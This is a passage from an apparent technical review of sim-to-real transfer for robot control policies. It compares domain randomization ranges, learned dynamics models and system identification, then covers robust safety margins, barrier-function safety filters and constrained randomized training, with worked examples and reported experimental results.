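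- **Narrow range:** the added mass varies from −1 to 3 kg and the friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.2. Both tests lie outside this range.
- **Wide range:** the added mass varies from −1 to 20 kg and the friction coefficient from 0.05 to 1.5, which includes both tests.
- **History encoder:** Rapid Motor Adaptation, trained on the wide range. The policy also receives a summary of the hidden conditions, inferred from recent sensor readings.
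- **System identification:** an algorithm finds the added mass and friction that best reproduce recordings from the test condition, and a policy then trains in a simulator with those values.
- **Learned dynamics:** Dai and colleagues' own method, which retrains the narrow-range policy inside a neural network fitted to the same recordings.

The policies were trained in one simulator, Isaac Sim, and tested in another, MuJoCo. Each test lasted 1,000 simulated seconds, with a new commanded speed and direction every 10 seconds. The success rate is the share of these 100 segments that the robot completed without failure. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the spread between runs in brackets.

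| Method | Success with payload | Success on slippery floor | Speed error with payload (m/s) | Speed error on slippery floor (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | 3.3% (±2.3) | 53.7% (±13.1) | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Wide range | 0% | 0% | not given | not given |
| History encoder | 70.0% (±25.9) | 94.7% (±5.1) | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| System identification | 96.0% (±6.1) | 0% | 0.32 | 1.07 |
| Learned dynamics | 97.3% (±1.2) | 98.7% (±1.2) | 0.24 | 0.27 |

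### Why the policies failed

With the payload, the robot weighed 34 kg, while the heaviest robot in the narrow range weighed 22 kg. The narrow-range policy didn't produce enough torque to support the load, and the robot collapsed backwards soon after the start. The motors were strong enough, since the retrained policy carried the same load with slightly less torque on average.

On the slippery floor, the narrow-range policy pushed too hard horizontally against the ground. A foot slips when its horizontal push exceeds the friction coefficient times the vertical force. A push of 0.3 times the vertical force is safe on every floor in the narrow range, but the foot slips when the coefficient is 0.25. The robot still completed about half of the segments, so leaving the range does not always cause immediate failure. The loss in performance depends on how far outside the range the robot is, and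 on how much its movements rely on the strength or grip that it lacks.

The wide-range policy failed differently. It lowered the robot's centre of mass so far that the robot walked on its knees, which kept it stable across the whole range. Dai and colleagues counted this as a failure because the task was to walk upright, so the 0% does not mean the robot fell in every segment.

The reward helps explain the kneeling. With the weights Dai and colleagues list, the robot earns up to 2.25 points per step for accurately tracking the commanded speed and turning rate. It loses 0.09 points if its body is 0.3 m too low, and 0.5 if two knees are on the ground. A kneeling robot that follows its commands therefore keeps most of its reward, whereas one that falls under a 20 kg load loses any further reward. A heavier penalty for kneeling might have produced a different gait with the same randomization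 range.

The history encoder was trained on the same wide range and usually kept the robot walking, so a wide range doesn't by itself force a robot onto its knees. But its success with the payload varied greatly between training runs, and its speed error was almost twice that of the retrained policy. On the slippery floor, the two performed almost equally well.

System identification worked well for the payload but failed on the slippery floor, where it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 instead of 0.25. The resulting policy relied on more than three times the available grip. It did worse than the narrow-range policy, which had at least trained on floors with a coefficient of 0.4. Dai and colleagues don't explain the wrong estimate. One possible cause is that a foot moves the same way on any floor with enough grip to prevent slipping, so only slips reveal much about the coefficient.

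### Retraining in a learned dynamics model

Dai and colleagues' method replaces the simulator with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its last 16 states and actions. It has four steps:

1. Train the policy and the network together in the narrow-range simulator.
2. Run 20 different policies in the test condition for about 30 minutes in total and record the results. Most of these policies are earlier versions saved during training.
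3. Adjust the network until its predictions fit the recordings.
4. Continue training the policy on the network's predictions, with no further use of the robot.

The reward depends on quantities that the robot's sensors don't measure, such as its forward speed. A second part of the network learns in simulation to predict them and stays fixed afterwards. With the payload, fitting the rest of the network to the recordings reduced the error in predicted forward speed from 0.49 to 0.11 m/s.

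The main danger is that the policy learns to exploit the network's mistakes. When the network was trained on recordings of only one policy, it predicted steady walking for another policy that fell at once in the simulator. Variety in the recordings mattered more than their number. With 40,000 recorded steps in every case, the retrained policy scored 0.15 when the recordings came from one policy, 0.42 when they came from 50, and 0.90 when they came from 320.

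Dai and colleagues take two further precautions against this exploitation. First, the network makes several predictions of each next state, and the reward falls when they disagree. Without this penalty, success on the slippery floor dropped from 93.6% to 77.6% in a separate set of simulated tests. A penalty ten times as strong reduced success to 60.4%, because the policy explored too little. Second, each predicted run is limited to 100 steps, or 2 seconds. With 1,000-step runs, prediction errors accumulated and success fell to 12.6%.

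A learned model can in principle reproduce effects that the simulator's equations lack, which is one of Dai and colleagues' reasons for using it. The tests in MuJoCo changed the mass and the friction, which the original simulator could already vary, so they barely tested this advantage. For the payload, fitting two numbers gave almost the same success rate as retraining in the learned model, but less accurate walking.

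Dai and colleagues tested only the narrow-range policy and the adapted policy on the real robot, with five trials in each condition, so the ranking of the other methods rests on simulation alone. The narrow-range policy failed every time. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and in all five on a plastic sheet coated with oil. This is a large improvement, but five trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A policy that succeeds 55% of the time would still pass all five trials about 5% of the time.

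The adapted policy also benefited from about 30 minutes of recordings from each condition. A robot that steps onto an unexpected patch of oil has no such recordings, and collecting them is risky when its current policy keeps failing. Dai and colleagues name safer data collection as future work.

### An effect missing from the randomized parameters

Widening a range cannot help if the parameter that matters isn't varied at all. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a case with Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot. They first randomized the usual joint properties, including inertia, damping and motor strength, but left out static friction, the resistance a motor must overcome before a joint moves. The real robot could walk backwards but fell when it tried to walk forwards.

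Static friction in an unloaded lower-leg motor measured 0.98% of the motor's maximum torque, compared with 0.13% for the Go1, a widely used four-legged robot. Removing the rings that make the joints waterproof reduced this friction by 70%, but the robot needed them for its work.

Hu and colleagues then put the measured friction into the simulator, and the robot stood still throughout training. They suspect that the friction suppressed the erratic movements that learning begins with. Adding the friction in small increments produced a policy that made the real robot shake badly. They solved the problem by randomizing static friction from zero to 1.2 times the measured value. Low values made learning easier, and higher values prepared the policy for the real joints. The robot then walked steadily and climbed stairs, although Hu and colleagues give no success rates for these results.

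Widening the range clearly helped here, but only after the engineers had identified the missing effect. Until then the mismatch was structural, because no combination of the randomized values could reproduce joints that stick. The policy that fell also used Rapid Motor Adaptation, so it had access to recent history, but this did not make up for an effect that was absent from training.

An earlier test in a second simulator did not predict the results on the real robot. In that simulator, the policy trained without static friction performed best, while the one that later succeeded on the real robot jittered and jumped. Two simulators can omit the same effect, which is also a reason for caution about Dai and colleagues' simulated comparison.

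### Ranges set too high or too low

A range can also include the right parameter and still lie in the wrong place. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) describe three such errors with ANYmal, a four-legged robot:

- **Payload set too high:** the robot held its body unrealistically high, which moved its centre of mass beyond the limit of stability, and it tipped over.
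- **Payload set too low:** the robot crouched close to the ground, which increased the torque in its joints and the risk that its feet would hit something.
- **Ground friction set too high:** the robot relied on grip that the real floor did not provide, and it slipped and fell.

The payload errors make sense if the policy learns to offset the sag caused by the loads used in training. The same commands would then lift the body too far under a lighter load and not far enough under a heavier one. Danesh and colleagues give no trial counts for these failures, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often. All three policies appeared to walk normally in simulation, where the mistaken range also determined the test conditions.

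To catch such errors before deployment, Danesh and colleagues use several critics, neural networks that estimate future reward from a state and action. Training penalizes wrong estimates on data from the current range. On data from a slightly wider range, it penalizes estimates that are too consistent with the rewards that follow. The critics therefore tend to agree under familiar conditions and disagree under unfamiliar ones.

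The engineers then record the real robot under a safe default policy and calculate how much the critics' outputs differ on those recordings. If the difference exceeds a threshold, they widen the range, train further and check again. They set the threshold so that about 95% of the data from familiar simulators would pass.

Danesh and colleagues made ten recordings for the ANYmal robot. When the added mass in training ranged from −1 to 1 kg, the disagreement exceeded the threshold, so they did not deploy the policy. The policy passed after they widened the range to −3 to 3 kg, still narrower than the simulator's default of −5 to 5 kg, and trained it further. They adjusted the friction range in the same way. The robot then completed every 60-second trial on concrete, carpet and coated stone, including tests with a 3 kg payload.

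These trials support the decision to deploy the second policy, but they can't establish whether the first would have failed. The check also depends on recordings that represent the robot's future conditions, so a policy that passes on dry concrete may still be unsafe on oil. High disagreement doesn't show which parameter is at fault. Danesh and colleagues widen one range at a time, and if the disagreement never falls below the threshold, they advise engineers to stop and re-examine the ranges or the recordings.

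### When randomization helps

Other experiments support randomization, though often under easier conditions. *GzDRL* (2026) reports a simulated test in which a small drone balanced an inverted pendulum. Varying the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10% during training slightly lowered the training reward, from 428 to 398. But over 1,000 test runs with randomized dynamics, the policy trained with this variation earned 643 on average, compared with 440 for the policy trained on fixed values. The range was narrow, and the test used the same kind of variation as the randomized training.

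For robot arms that use cameras, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found the highest real-world success when all the randomized factors, including camera position, table height, background and lighting, varied together. Varying camera position and table height helped most. This is good evidence for broadly randomizing what a robot sees, but the experiment did not vary friction or mass. Unlike a change in lighting, which usually leaves the correct movement unchanged, a heavier load requires a different force.

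Tests in simulation can fail to show the value of randomization. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained policies with and without randomization, then tested them in a simulator with the randomization switched off. The policies performed similarly. On the hardest terrain, 88% of the robots trained without randomization survived, compared with 78% of those trained with it, while the randomized policy was slightly faster on average.

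Randomization made little difference in simulation, but on the real bicycle, policies trained without it caused strong vibrations and immediate falls. Jenelten and colleagues had also switched off the simulated sensor noise for this comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from varied physics and how much from noisy readings.

Jenelten and colleagues trained their bicycle robot with friction randomized from 0.5 to 1.2, a range they considered conservative, but 20 of the 67 trail runs they analysed ended when the wheels slipped on dry gravel and the robot couldn't recover. The gravel may have been more slippery than the training range allowed, or loose stones may behave in ways that no single friction coefficient reproduces. Another 23 runs ended after the robot left the track, and 14 ended in collisions with narrow obstacles that were mostly invisible to the policy.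 A better friction range would have prevented few of those failures.

### The trade of precision for robustness

A wider range can make a policy less precise even on a perfectly ordinary robot. The robot with one coordinate, x′ = x + bu, shows why. Suppose b, the effect of one unit of command, is equally likely to take any value from 1 − w to 1 + w. With the command u = −kx and a starting error of 1, the average squared error after one step is

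1 − 2k + k²(1 + w²/3),

which is smallest at k = 1/(1 + w²/3). On the nominal robot, where b = 1, the ideal gain is 1. Any wider range leads to a smaller gain, so the robot undershoots:

| Range of b | Best average gain k | Error left on the nominal robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.923 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.787 | 21.3% |

In return, the cautious gain does better on robots that respond strongly. At b = 1.9, a gain of 1 leaves an error of −0.9, while a gain of 0.787 leaves about −0.5. For small w, the loss of precision grows roughly with the square of the width, so modest randomization reduces precision very little here. A policy with memory can avoid most of the later loss if its estimate of b is good.

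Real policies can also lose precision when the range is too narrow. Cha and colleagues trained their humanoid's walking policy on three ranges and measured how closely it followed a commanded forward speed. The error was 0.35 m/s with the narrow range, 0.20 m/s with the middle range and 0.27 m/s with the wide range. The range had little effect on the errors in sideways speed and turning. Cha and colleagues report that wider ranges generally help under unfamiliar dynamics, but that very wide ones can make the policy too conservative under normal conditions.

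*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found a similar pattern across simulated tasks and several training algorithms. Narrow randomization often improved on training with fixed values, but widening the range further could undo the gain. The best width varied with both the task and the algorithm. Part of the loss may occur because a more varied set of simulators is harder to master in the same amount of training.

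How wide the range should be therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is. A robot that carries boxes across a warehouse may still do its job if it walks slowly and slightly off course, but a robot that inserts a plug into a socket needs to be more accurate. Unlikely combinations of parameters make the trade-off worse. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that the policy can learn the wrong behaviour from them, and recommends ranges that account for dependencies between parameters. For example, a robot with a heavier torso should usually also have a larger moment of inertia.

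### When to measure instead of widening the range

Measurement can reduce the uncertainty without this loss of precision. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum. The engineer initially guessed that the mass and length were both 1, but the hidden pendulum had a mass of 2 and a length of 1.5. Scores were negative, and values closer to zero were better.

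A policy trained on the initial guess scored −771. Training over masses and lengths from 0.3 to 3, a range that included the true pendulum, gave a statistically indistinguishable score of −749. After ten measurement runs on the hidden pendulum, a policy trained on the estimated values scored −344. Randomizing by 50% on either side of the estimates made the score significantly worse. The estimates were still imperfect after 50 runs, so a policy can benefit from measurement before the values are exact.

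These conditions favoured measurement. Only two numbers were unknown, the simulator had the right equations, and the random commands used for measurement could not damage anything. The widest ranges may also have needed more training than they received. When the initial guess was further from the truth and no measurements were available, widening the range did help.

In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the payload estimate was good enough for 96% success, but the same approach estimated friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, which led to 0% success. A range of 50% on either side of that friction estimate, about 0.45 to 1.34, would still have excluded the true value. The width of the range has to reflect how much can be learned about each parameter from the recordings, so a fixed percentage won't work for all of them.

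*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends measuring the important dynamics first, randomizing over the remaining uncertainty, and testing the policy on both the nominal robot and settings outside its training data. This works best for quantities that the simulator represents, that can be estimated from the robot's movements, and that stay the same after measurement. A payload's mass often meets these conditions, since an engineer can weigh the payload before the robot sets off, but floor friction may differ at the next step.

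## How do safety margins absorb model error, and what do they cost?

A safety margin allows for error in the robot's model without correcting the model. Engineers estimate how wrong the model could be, work out the worst effect of an error that size, and reserve enough room for it. This makes the robot slower or reduces the space it can use, even when the model is accurate.

### The small-gain condition

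In classical robust control, the margin limits how strongly the controller may react. The designer starts from an unstructured error bound, G(1 + WΔ), where G is the model, W is the largest relative error at each frequency, and Δ is an unknown factor of magnitude at most 1. The designer then calculates T, the combined response of the model and controller to a requested motion. T is close to 1 for slow motions, which the robot follows, and close to 0 for very fast ones, which it hardly follows.

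An error in the model disturbs the motion, and the controller reacts. The reaction passes through the same inaccurately modelled robot and causes a new disturbance. Each trip around this loop multiplies the disturbance by at most |WT|, so it dies out if

|W(ω) T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency ω.

This is the small-gain condition. If the relative error could reach 10 at some frequency, T has to stay below 0.1 there.

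A simple model of a robot joint assumes that the joint always turns at the commanded speed. If the controller commands a speed of k times the position error, then |T| = k/√(k² + ω²), and k has no upper limit in the model. But if the real joint has a springy gearbox that vibrates 10 times a second (ω ≈ 63 radians per second) with a light damping ratio of 0.05, then at that frequency the joint moves ten times as far as the model predicts, and a quarter of a cycle late. The relative error is therefore about 10, and the small-gain condition requires k to be below about 6.3 per second.

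In the model, the joint removes about 63% of a position error in 1/k seconds. Allowing for the vibration raises this time from 0.017 seconds, at k = 60, to at least 0.16 seconds. The joint is slower in every task, including those that would never have set off the vibration.

If a heavier load slowed the vibration to 5 times a second, with the same damping ratio, the limit on k would fall to about 3.1. A designer who had not chosen W to cover both cases could pick k = 5, which would be stable without the heavier load and unstable with it. The small-gain limit is exact in this example, but it can be stricter than necessary, as it was for Schuster's process.

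### Tube model predictive control

A stable robot can still hit a wall. Model predictive control can include such limits, because it plans several steps ahead, and tube model predictive control also reserves room around the plan. The designer proceeds in four steps:

1. Bound the error that the model can make in one step.
2. Choose a feedback rule that pulls the robot back towards the plan, and calculate how far the two can drift apart. The set of possible deviations is the tube.
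3. Shrink the allowed set of states by the tube, and the allowed commands by the largest correction the feedback might need.
4. Plan with the ordinary model inside the smaller limits.

For example, a robot's position x must stay within 1 m of zero, and each command u can move the robot by up to 0.5 m. Its next position is x′ = x + u + w, where the model error w is at most 0.1 m in either direction. The controller adds a correction of −0.5e to the planned command, where e is the robot's deviation from the plan, so the next deviation is e′ = 0.5e + w. The largest possible deviation grows from 0.1 m to 0.15 m, then 0.175 m, and levels off at 0.2 m. The plan must therefore stay within 0.8 m of zero and use commands of at most 0.4 m, because a correction may need the remaining 0.1 m.

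With errors of up to 0.5 m, the tube would extend 1 m on each side, and the only plan left would be to stay at zero. Stronger feedback narrows the tube. In the original example, a rule that corrects the whole deviation at every step would halve its width. But unmodelled vibration limits how strong the feedback can be, so a robot with flexible joints may need both a slower controller and a wider tube.

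The tube's width also depends on how the designer bounds the error. A single worst-case bound, as in the 2021 method, keeps the tube wide even when the robot is barely moving.

### The robust barrier condition

A control barrier function needs no plan. It restricts each command directly, through a function h that is non-negative on the safe region. If the robot moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is its motion without a command and g is the effect of the command, the ordinary condition is

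∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −αh.

The left side is the predicted rate of change of h. The robot can approach the limit quickly while h is large, but must not get any closer once h reaches zero. The constant α sets how late the robot can start slowing down.

Now add a disturbance d, with a size of at most δ and an unknown direction. It changes the rate by ∇h·d. The worst disturbance points directly against ∇h and lowers the rate by |∇h|δ, so the condition becomes

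∇h·(f + gu) − |∇h|δ ≥ −αh.

For a cart that approaches a wall at a commanded speed u, h can be the distance to the wall. With α = 2 per second and δ = 0.1 m/s, the ordinary condition is u ≤ 2h and the robust one is u ≤ 2h − 0.1. The robust cart stops 5 cm from the wall if nothing disturbs it. If something pushes it towards the wall at the full 0.1 m/s, it stops at the wall. Under the ordinary condition, the same push would carry it 5 cm too far. A larger α would shrink the 5 cm gap, but the cart would have to brake later and harder.

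The guarantee fails if the real disturbance exceeds δ. A push of 0.3 m/s would carry even the robust cart 10 cm past the limit. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, studied how to limit the damage when an error adds to the command. They subtract two terms from the predicted rate, γ₁|∇h·g| and γ₂|∇h·g|². If the error is no larger than γ₁, the robot stays in the original safe region. If it has a larger size D, the robot stays where

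h ≥ −(D − γ₁)² / (4γ₂α).

Doubling the excess over γ₁ therefore quadruples the possible violation. The γ₁ term alone gives no such general bound on the violation once the error exceeds γ₁. The controller doesn't need to know D, but an engineer needs it to calculate how far the robot might go past the limit. The quadratic term also makes the robot more cautious all the time. Nanayakkara and colleagues show that any ordinary barrier function can take these extra terms if commands are unlimited, but no real motor can carry out unlimited commands.

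### Errors that grow with the command

A constant δ suits a push from outside. A changed load is different because it alters the effect of the command itself. Suppose the real effect is g(1 + Δ)u, with Δ anywhere between −r and r. For a single command u, the condition becomes

∇h·(f + gu) − r|∇h·g||u| − |∇h|δ ≥ −αh.

The margin now grows with |u|, so it is largest when the robot needs a strong command to avoid a limit. Based on mass alone, the same force accelerates Dai and colleagues' two-legged robot only 56% as much with its 15 kg payload as without it, so a designer who modelled the unloaded robot would need r to be at least 0.44.

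This margin can slow the cart without reducing the space it can use. If r = 0.2 and there is no outside disturbance, the cart must satisfy 1.2u ≤ 2h. It approaches the wall about 17% more slowly than the ordinary condition allows, but it can still reach it. If the designer instead used a constant margin based on a top speed of 1 m/s, δ would be 0.2 m/s and the cart would stop 10 cm short of the wall, although the actual error there is almost zero.

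Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. If the cart is on a belt that carries it towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, and it can drive away from the wall at up to 1 m/s, it needs (1 − r)u ≥ 0.5 to be sure of holding its position at the wall. When r = 0.2, a command of 0.625 m/s is enough. When r = 0.5, the cart needs its full 1 m/s, and when r = 0.6, it would need 1.25 m/s, which is more than its maximum. Once r reaches 1, no commanded speed is enough, because the designer can't rule out that the command has no effect.

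When the condition has no solution, no available command is guaranteed to keep the cart from hitting the wall, though the cart may still avoid it because the real load could be lighter than the worst case. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the software violate the condition at a penalty and still return a command, so the robot keeps running without the guarantee.

### Filtering a learned policy

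Engineers can apply these conditions to a policy without retraining it. They place a safety filter between the policy and the motors. At each step the policy proposes a command u_π, and the filter finds the command u that will

minimize ‖u − u_π‖² subject to the robust barrier condition and the motor limits.

If the proposed command satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged. With a constant δ and simple motor limits, choosing the command is a quadratic program, a type of problem computers solve quickly.

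The guarantee is that h never becomes negative, whatever the policy proposes, as long as the robot starts in the safe region, δ bounds the error, and the filter finds a permitted command at every moment. This holds even in situations the policy never met in training. Domain randomization provides no such guarantee. However, the filter doesn't ensure that the robot completes its task. For example, if the policy keeps trying to drive through a wall, the robot will remain stopped in front of it.

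The function h must also suit the robot. Distance to the wall was enough for a cart that changes speed instantly, but a heavy robot needs an h that includes its speed and braking distance. If braking distance grows on a wet floor, the safe region shrinks, and a margin on the old h may not be enough. Real filters also update the command at intervals, so h can fall a little further between updates than the continuous-time condition allows.

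The condition on δ is the hardest to check. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) point out that engineers usually don't know the model error. A margin that is too small may not protect the robot, and one that is too large can leave the filter without a solution. The software may not reveal that a margin is too small. If δ comes from tests on dry floors and the robot steps on oil, the filter may satisfy its inequality at every step while the robot slides past the limit.

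### A robot arm with different payloads

A disturbance observer reduces the need for a large δ by estimating the model error while the robot runs. It predicts the robot's motion from the model and the command, compares the prediction with the measured position, and adjusts an estimated disturbance d̂ to account for the difference. In simplified form, the barrier condition becomes

∇h·(f + gu + d̂) − |∇h|Γ ≥ −αh,

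where Γ bounds the error in the estimate. If the disturbance is large but steady, as gravity is for an arm holding still, Γ can be much smaller than δ.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots*, tested this on a PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm. Their controller could send speed commands but couldn't change the arm's built-in motor controller. Its model deliberately left out gravity and friction. The arm carried 1, 1.5 or 2 kg and had to stay on one side of a virtual wall. They compared a barrier based on this model alone against their own observer method and a 2022 observer method by Daş and Murray. The table gives the lowest clearance each method reached with any of the payloads, and a negative number means the arm crossed the wall.

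| Barrier | Lowest clearance |
|---|---|
| Crude model alone | 5.9 mm |
| Zhang and colleagues' observer, no error bound | −0.4 mm |
| Daş and Murray's observer, no error bound | −0.6 mm |
| Zhang and colleagues' observer, with error bound | 26.1 mm |
| Daş and Murray's observer, with error bound | 56.8 mm |

With the barrier based on the crude model, the arm never crossed the wall, though its clearance varied with the payload. With either observer, the clearance was consistent across payloads, but without Γ the arm crossed the wall slightly. Adding Γ kept the arm on the safe side but lost several centimetres of usable space. The better observer reduced that loss by more than half.

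The payload test alone therefore gives little reason to prefer the robust methods over the crude barrier. Stronger evidence comes from two further tests in which the error pushed the arm directly towards the limit. In one, a constant 6 volts on the waist motor drove the arm towards the wall. In the other, the limit lay below the arm, and gravity, which the model omitted, pulled it down. In both tests, the arm crossed the limit with the crude barrier but stayed on the safe side with Zhang and colleagues' method. A nominal barrier may do well in one test only because the missing forces act in a harmless direction.

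The method still assumes a known limit on how fast the disturbance can change. With the observer settings in these tests, the estimate of a steadily changing disturbance trails the true value by about 38 milliseconds. Gear wear changes the disturbance far too slowly for this lag to matter. But when the arm picks up a load, the disturbance jumps, and the estimate briefly still reflects the empty arm. A faster observer would catch up sooner but would also react more to noise in the position sensor. The payload tests varied the weight between runs, so they did not include such a jump.

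Zhang and colleagues calculated Γ from the fastest change they recorded in the arm's disturbance estimates. This is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the disturbance will never change faster. The observer also combines payload, friction and outside pushes into one estimate, so it corrects for their total effect without identifying the cause.

### A soft robot that never touches

Too much caution can stop a robot from doing tasks that require contact. *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with a soft arm made of two air-driven segments, each about 12 cm long. A fixed sequence of pressures made the arm push against a flexible plastic sheet. The researchers knew the sheet's stiffness, so they converted a limit on force into a limit on the position of the arm's tip, which a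 barrier function enforced.

They tried three levels of caution and measured the smallest unused share of the force limit. A value of 1 means the arm never touched the sheet, and a negative value means it exceeded the limit.

| Caution | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | −1.00 | −0.21 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every filtered run stayed within the force limit. At the high setting, the arm did so by avoiding contact altogether, which would make it useless for tasks such as pressing gently on a patient's tissue.

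Dickson and colleagues chose the constants behind these levels by hand, and none of the levels corresponds to a bound on model error. The tests therefore show that the settings left enough margin on this robot, but not how much model error they can tolerate. At the medium setting, the arm used 83% of the force limit on hardware, compared with 58% in simulation. A sheet 20% stiffer than expected would have used up the remaining margin if the tip had pushed it in equally far. The filter also protected only the tip, and in some tests other parts of the arm touched the sheet.

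More caution did not always improve the motion. Dickson and colleagues often saw oscillations, and settings about ten times more cautious than the high setting produced very large commands. With much less cautious settings, the arm exceeded the force limit, which they attribute mainly to it moving too far between control updates.

### Margins that always leave a permitted command

A safety filter that permits no command is a particular problem when the robot is near its limits. Dynamic safety margins address this by keeping a backup controller available. The margin measures how close the robot would come to any limit if the backup controller took over now and steered it towards a fixed target. If the margin is positive, the backup manoeuvre is safe.

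*Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) proves that margins of this kind satisfy the robust barrier condition when the backup target is treated as part of the state. The filter can then choose both the command and how to move the target. It always has a solution because it is always allowed to use the backup controller's command and hold the target still.

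They give two ways to calculate the margin. One uses a Lyapunov function, which resembles an energy and doesn't rise under the backup controller except very close to the target, where disturbances can raise it slightly. The margin is the difference between the lowest energy at which the robot could break a limit and its present energy. The other predicts the backup trajectory and surrounds it with a tube of radius

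(c_d/c)(1 − e^(−ct)) d_max,

where d_max is the largest disturbance, c_d measures its effect on the robot, and c is the rate at which the backup controller brings neighbouring trajectories together. Like the tube in the earlier example, this one widens at first and then levels off.

Freire and colleagues tested the energy and tube versions of the filter on a simulated cart that had to stay within 0.8 m of its starting point, although its main controller's target was 1 m. The motor could accelerate the cart at up to 20 m/s², and disturbances could reach 2 m/s². A filter without robustness reached the edge of the region fastest, but it slightly broke the limits and needed a slack variable to keep working. Both robust versions stayed within every limit without slack. The tube version responded faster than the energy version but settled further from the limit, because the shape of its tube fitted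 the boundary poorly.

The benefit was clearer for an inverted pendulum that had to stay within 12 degrees of upright. The filter without robustness worked well at first, but failed after about 6.5 seconds, when disturbances pushed the pendulum beyond what the slack variable could handle. Both robust filters kept the pendulum within the limit.

The proof still requires a known bound on the disturbance and a backup controller that stabilizes the robot. It also assumes the disturbance is added to the motion. The effect of a changed payload grows with the command, so the proof would cover it only if the designer raised the bound to account for the largest command. That would bring back some of the unnecessary caution. The simulated disturbances stayed within the assumed bounds, so these tests don't show what happens when the bound is wrong.

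### Margins certified from data

If engineers can't calculate the model error, they can try to learn a suitable margin while the robot operates. Trakas and colleagues start with a large fallback margin and, after every step, measure how far h fell below the model's prediction. They then test a list of smaller margins to find any that the shortfall would rarely have exceeded.

Each candidate margin has an evidence score that starts at 1. In one example, the score rises by 5% after each step where the shortfall stays within the margin and falls by 45% after each step where it doesn't. A margin is certified when its score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the shortfall never exceeds the margin. If the chance of exceeding the margin were at least 10% at every step, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however often the engineer checks the score, and the steps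 don't have to be independent.

A certificate is based on a past test, so the filter can use the smaller margin only if the risk can't have risen too much since then. Trakas and colleagues calculate a limit on this rise from how far the robot's state and command have changed and how much the disturbances may have changed. If the possible rise is too large, the filter returns to the fallback margin.

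They simulated a wheeled robot in a maze, running each method 200 times. They allowed at most a 30% chance per step that the shortfall would exceed the margin. The results below are for their least cautious certified version in one of five groups of settings.

| Filter | Average margin, as a share of the fallback | Mission time | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 42.2 s | 55.7% |
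| No margin | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Certified margin | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Fallback margin | 1 | 54.4 s | 0% |

The fallback margin added 5.7 seconds to the mission compared with a filter that had no margin. Certification recovered 3.1 of those seconds, but the robot then broke the barrier condition on 7.4% of steps. On those steps, h fell faster than the filter should allow, which may be harmless in open space and does not by itself mean the robot hit a wall.

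Quantile tracking, which adjusts the margin to achieve a target error rate on average, had almost the same mission time and average margin as the certified margins. But the estimated risk exceeded 30% on at least one step in 65.5% of quantile tracking runs, compared with none of the runs with certified margins. Trakas and colleagues' theorem limits the risk at every step of a run, with 80% confidence in these settings, so low risk on some steps can't offset high risk on others.

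A 30% risk per step is still far too high to guarantee a safe mission. Trakas and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe region at any point in a run. With the settings in the table, that bound reaches 100% just five steps after a smaller margin could first come into use. A much lower permitted risk would give a more useful bound, but the robot would need more data to certify any margin.

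The data don't establish that the fallback margin is large enough under all conditions and always leaves a permitted command, or that the engineer knows how quickly the risk can rise, but the method also depends on both. Trakas and colleagues could satisfy both requirements in the maze because they had defined the disturbances. If a real floor suddenly became wet, the filter could keep using a margin certified on dry ground, and even the fallback might be too small.

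## Does randomized training keep a robot within its safety limits?

A safety filter restricts a policy after training. Engineers can instead build the limits into training by giving the policy a cost budget as well as a reward. With domain randomization, the policy has to stay within that budget across many simulated versions of the robot. A policy that meets its budget in simulation can still exceed it on the real robot, even when every simulator is nearly correct.

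### When every simulator understates the cost

Randomized training with a budget d looks for the policy π that will

maximize E_ξ[J_ξ(π)] subject to E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d,

where J_ξ and C_ξ are the expected total reward and cost in the simulator with parameters ξ. Because the constraint applies only to the average, low costs in some simulators can offset costs above the budget in others.

Requiring every simulator to meet the budget separately would prevent this, but it would not help when all the simulators understate the cost. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states. A robot begins in the first state and chooses a bold or a careful action. Either action leads at random to a fast state or a slow state, where the robot stays permanently. In the fast state it earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, and in the slow state it gets neither.

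In every simulator, the bold action leads to the fast state 60% of the time and the careful action 50% of the time. On the real robot, they lead there 70% and 60% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost of staying in the fast state is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so each action's expected cost is 9 times its chance of leading there.

| Action | Cost in simulation | Cost in reality |
|---|---|---|
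| Bold | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Careful | 4.5 | 5.4 |

The cost budget is 5.4. Reward equals cost in this example, so training selects the bold action, which just meets the budget in simulation but exceeds it by 0.9 in reality. The careful action would have been safe, but it earns less reward.

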